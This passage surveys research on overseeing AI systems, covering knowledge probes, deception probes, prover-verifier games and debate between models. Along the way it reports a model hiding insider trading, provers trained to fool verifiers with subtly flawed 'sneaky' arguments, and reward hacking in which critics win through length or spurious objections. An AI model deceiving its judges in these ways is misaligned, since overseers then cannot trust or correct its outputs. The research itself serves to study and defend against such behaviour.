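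These networks had not learned anything, so the result does not yet concern knowledge. Training creates patterns that the method doesn't track, and the Center expects to need extra advice about which patterns matter. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further worry that the explanation would have to cover a model's hidden scheming reliably, although scheming may contribute nothing to the model's measured performance, without also working through countless other irrelevant details. In a 2026 comment on it, a researcher who had returned to the Center wrote that the Center now has much clearer answers to most of these questions.

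The Center's most relevant idea for the vault is mechanistic anomaly detection. The predictor ordinarily forecasts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there, but when a screen hides a theft, the predictor forecasts the same picture for a different reason. A program that could distinguish the two reasons could warn the owner, even if the owner understood neither. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody has formulated this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the Center has mostly set it aside while it works on simpler questions.

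### Reading a model's internal state

Other researchers look for knowledge inside today's language models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that make up its internal state. Researchers train a probe, usually a simple weighted sum of these numbers, to distinguish true statements from false ones. A probe is a small reporter, and it too may learn something other than the truth.

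In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues tested whether probes work when a model's answers are wrong. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever a certain name appeared in the question, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then measured how reliably each method ranked true answers above false ones. By this measure, the best probe recovered 89% of the accuracy that the models' own answers lost when the name was present. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75%. The vault's reporter would have to make a larger version of this step from easy questions to hard ones.

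Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested in 2025 whether models contain more factual knowledge than their answers show. They collected up to 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three openly available models. They then ranked the answers in two ways, by the probability the model gave to each answer and by a probe of the model's internal state. The probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases it ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

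Also in 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probes on simple examples, such as instructions to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on more realistic ones, including a scenario in which the model hides insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still considered them too weak to be a robust defence.

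A probe for deception looks for signs that a model is saying something it does not believe. If the model believes a falsehood, there may be no such signs. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) also hypothesises that standard safety training could hide a model's knowledge, much as a deliberate attacker could. Earlier results about undetectable behaviour assume that someone scrambles a network on purpose, so critics can object that those results don't apply to ordinary training. The paper tests its predictions on one artificial task, which is not enough to show how often safety training would have this effect in practice.

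None of these experiments tested facts that humans could not check. The researchers needed to know the right answers to score the probes, so their beliefs matched the truth on every scored question. A probe that had learned to track what people believe could have received the same scores.

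## Experiments on whether people and weaker models can check explanations

Other researchers test evaluators directly by showing people or weaker models an explanation, asking whether it is right, and counting how often the judgment is correct. To score the judgments, the researchers need questions whose answers they already know, so they mostly use mathematics problems, programming tasks and reading comprehension.

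### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding it only for right answers. It got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and late in training became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, were slower and less accurate on these solutions than on ones from before the training. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the judges made nearly twice as many errors.

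The proposed remedy is a game between a large model, called the prover, and a verifier that took about a thousandth as much computation to train. In each round, the verifier is first trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and then the prover is trained in two roles. It is rewarded in both for convincing the verifier, with right solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. The next verifier learns from the sneaky solutions, so the prover has to find new ways to fool it.

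Kirchner and colleagues tested the result on 75 paid contractors, excluded four who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as solutions from before the training. The researchers found this surprising because only a small model had judged the solutions during training.

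According to OpenAI, the helpful prover's accuracy improved only half as much as that of a model rewarded for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The verifier's size also affected training. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. When it was as large as the prover, training did not make it harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

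In later rounds, the sneaky solutions began to resemble obfuscated arguments. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had one flaw in otherwise sound reasoning, such as an equation that misstated a sentence in the problem. Ten contractors in a pilot became worse at judging sneaky solutions from round to round, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. Even the debaters cannot find the error in an obfuscated argument, but GPT-4 could still pick out the weak passage in these solutions, and a person with a pencil and a few more minutes probably could too.

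### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work. They first train a solver to get answers right, then train a translator to rewrite the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it, while keeping the same answer. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the translator was right 56.9% of the time and the solver 57.0%. Their version of the older method, which used the same small open models, reached 22.3%. They add that this version gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the gap.

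They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. The translator only has to preserve the solver's answer, so its explanation may have nothing to do with how the solver reached it. This doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants a verdict, provided the new argument is sound. But the solver gets 43% of the problems wrong, and the translator must then argue for a wrong answer, so the evaluator still has to be able to reject a bad argument.

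A right answer does not guarantee a sound explanation either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses artificial grade-school problems for which a program can check every step of the written reasoning. The researchers trained a model only on valid reasoning, yet on the hardest problems 31.6% of its right answers came with invalid reasoning. The prover-verifier experiments scored each solution by its final answer, so some of the solutions they counted as right may have contained faulty steps.

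Today's reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, but developers reward them mainly for the final answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether weaker models can use these steps. The researchers gave weaker models increasingly long openings of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how accurately they answered the same question. They used 84,396 chains from 12 models, on questions from mathematics, science and law-school admission tests. The reasoning of leading open models scored relatively poorly on this measure.

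People also have trouble with long chains of reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who looked for errors in them called them too long, repetitive and badly organised. They struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or followed several branches. Some checked individual steps against the web or their own knowledge, without relying on the argument.

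### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Most early debate experiments after 2020 used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters can read the passage, but the judge sees only their arguments and short quotations that a program has verified. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is often wrong.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of debate did not make human judges more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates between people. Their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the passage nor a debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and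 Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, cites an improvement of about 4% in the judge's accuracy from training debaters against each other.

These gains arise partly because the judge cannot see the passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters helped the judge find evidence more than evaluate it. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges and debaters the same information in 2024, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

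Consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that judges agree more often with stronger consultants, and so become less accurate as the consultant improves. A consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is bound to mislead some judges, so debate can look good just because the judge also hears from an opponent.

### People judging debates between models

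More recent experiments use questions people already have beliefs about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy for people judging claims about COVID-19. The AI systems could cite scientific articles, but the judges could not look at them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with people. It reports five experiments with 507 participants on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants then chose between two specific statements, one that matched the true belief and one that matched the false belief. In the aircraft example, one statement said that American policy in the 1970s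 restricted an existing market for such aircraft, and the other said that it only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the participant chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, a change small enough to be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable path towards human oversight of AI systems.

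The numbers support a weaker conclusion. In the debate group, 38 of 92 answers were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. If people had forgotten their first choice and tossed a coin, their accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. The consultancy group started at 51%, so tossing a coin would not have raised its accuracy. Afterward, the two groups differed by about nine points, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size.

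Carro and colleagues combined the judges who had read debates about their own question, including those who later discussed the question in groups, and found that 61.3% were right after reading. Judgements made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. When groups voted, with more weight for confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people did not add to accuracy. Even the best figure, 75%, is well below the 90% that the OpenAI team wanted from its debates about physics.

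### Weaker models as judges

Weaker AI systems could judge far more debates than people could, but they benefited from debate less reliably in experiments by Carro and colleagues. When the researchers gave the judges no initial beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

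Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when a model will benefit. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. A model stronger than the judge proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model could agree with it or criticise it. The judge could see the problem and the whole solution. In the baseline, the proposer also defended its solution, but there was no critic. The researchers scored the judge from 0 to 100, with equal weight on recognising right and wrong solutions.

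| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in the judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the changes in the second and third rows could be due to chance. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had the critic's objections, which it tended to summarise as if they were testimony.

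Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. An update that adds mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability. This makes sense because the judge must still be able to assess the decisive step after a critic points to it.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further replies made no measurable difference. In the theory of debate, a judge needs longer exchanges to settle harder questions. If one criticism is enough, these wrong solutions probably have short refutations.

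### Using debate to train a model

Debate faces a harder test during training, when a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise its own solutions, and the judge read both the solution and the criticism. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

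In the baseline, the judge gave higher and higher rewards, but the share of right answers eventually fell. With debate, the judge remained about as accurate as before, and the model kept its gains for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model that learned from the true answers. The researchers consider the stability more important than the extra two points. This is reasonable because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

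But debate introduced a new way to fool the judge, which favoured long replies. Before the researchers limited the length of criticisms, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think such hacking probably happens by default, and they describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

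The limit is a drawback in the harder cases, where Bob needs a long argument to show that Alice is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that it stops the critic from explaining some points clearly. Their judge also decided only whether the final answer was right, so the experiment does not show whether the model's reasoning became easier to check.

### A first attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play the prover-estimator game, which theorists designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover and estimator were both copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they also tried versions with three and eight billion. The questions came from QuALITY, and this time the estimator could read the passage. Larger commercial models judged the last subclaim in place of a human.

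The training failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and in Guan and Hou's example debate it gave nearly every subclaim a probability close to one half. The prover received negative or near-zero rewards and hardly changed during training. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The eight-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 training steps and did no better.

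Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not carry over to what models learn when developers train them in the usual way, and that scale is not the only reason. The second conclusion goes further than their evidence, because their prover barely changed in training and the experiment therefore cannot show how the incentives would affect a prover that changed more. They list the small models, shallow debates and noisy judging among the study's limitations. Their estimator also learned from labels marking whether each subclaim was true, whereas in the original game it loses what the prover gains.

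The experiment does not show whether obfuscated arguments would have appeared. Guan and Hou built no examples with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. Their debates were also too shallow to include the long chains of dependent subclaims in which it should arise. They propose to test for it only after the models can learn the ordinary game. The training failure is still a warning, because a protocol that nobody has managed to train is of little practical use, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the mathematics is right.

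### Whether any of these questions lacked a short explanation

None of these experiments set out to test knowledge that has no short explanation. A grade-school problem takes a few lines of arithmetic. One quotation is enough to answer many questions about a story, and anyone can look up whether supersonic passenger aircraft flew. Competition mathematics is harder, but a complete solution usually fits on a page. The judges found these questions difficult because they had little time, could not see the text, or lacked ability. Giving them the right page and an hour to read it would have removed most of the difficulty.

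The programming problems come closest to an exception. Like the claim that the diamond is safe, the claim that a program is right can be refuted by one counterexample (here an input on which the program fails) but may have no short proof. The results of Elasky and colleagues partly fit this asymmetry. In all three pairs that improved, critics mainly helped judges stop accepting wrong solutions. The score for recognising wrong solutions rose by more than 20 points, compared with 4 to 7 for right ones. But the critics could often settle a case with one failing input, and the researchers counted a program as right if it passed a finite set of tests.

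A better test is hard to design, because experimenters cannot score the judge on a question that only an AI system can answer. One solution is to start with a known answer and build the question from it. For example, an experimenter could multiply two large primes, as Bob could to test Alice, and would know where the factors were. The debaters would not know, so the dishonest one could always make an obfuscated argument. This would test whether a judge can resist such arguments. To test whether a judge can also accept true arguments that are long and fragile, the experimenter would need honest debaters who know things they cannot explain briefly, as the physicists did in 2020.

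### How high to set the bar

Barnes prefers well-trained, engaged judges and very reliable answers partly because of sample size. In her 2025 comment, she pointed out that a study testing only whether a method beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs a large sample, so each debate has to be cheap and therefore shallow.

An experiment needs far fewer judges to detect a large difference in accuracy than a small one. In the study by Carro and colleagues, accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 500 judges in each group. To distinguish 90% from 50%, they would need about 20 in each group, few enough that researchers could train them and give each one hours to follow the argument.

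Expecting judges to be right nearly every time is also useful for studying obfuscated arguments. A method could raise average accuracy from 60% to 75% and still fail on every question for which the dishonest debater has such an argument. The stricter standard gives researchers a reason to study each failure, which is how the OpenAI team noticed the problem in its debate about water jets. The drawback is that the results of a small study depend heavily on the skill of a few debaters.

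The replies to Barnes largely agreed. One said her experiments had met a higher standard than some later ones. Another said later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, so researchers need collections of questions designed to produce such arguments. A further reply put more weight on cost. Its author expects language models to carry over useful habits from questions with checkable answers to looser ones, so the practical value of debate depends on how expensive it is to make that transfer more reliable.

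The same reply proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater may describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics does not settle the question. The judge has to weigh arguments about which proof is more natural or clear, as someone asking for research advice would. The debates are easy to score because experimenters can look up the answer. The reply's author did not know what independent evidence would look like here, and so did not know whether honest debaters could find the stable arguments that prover-estimator debate needs.
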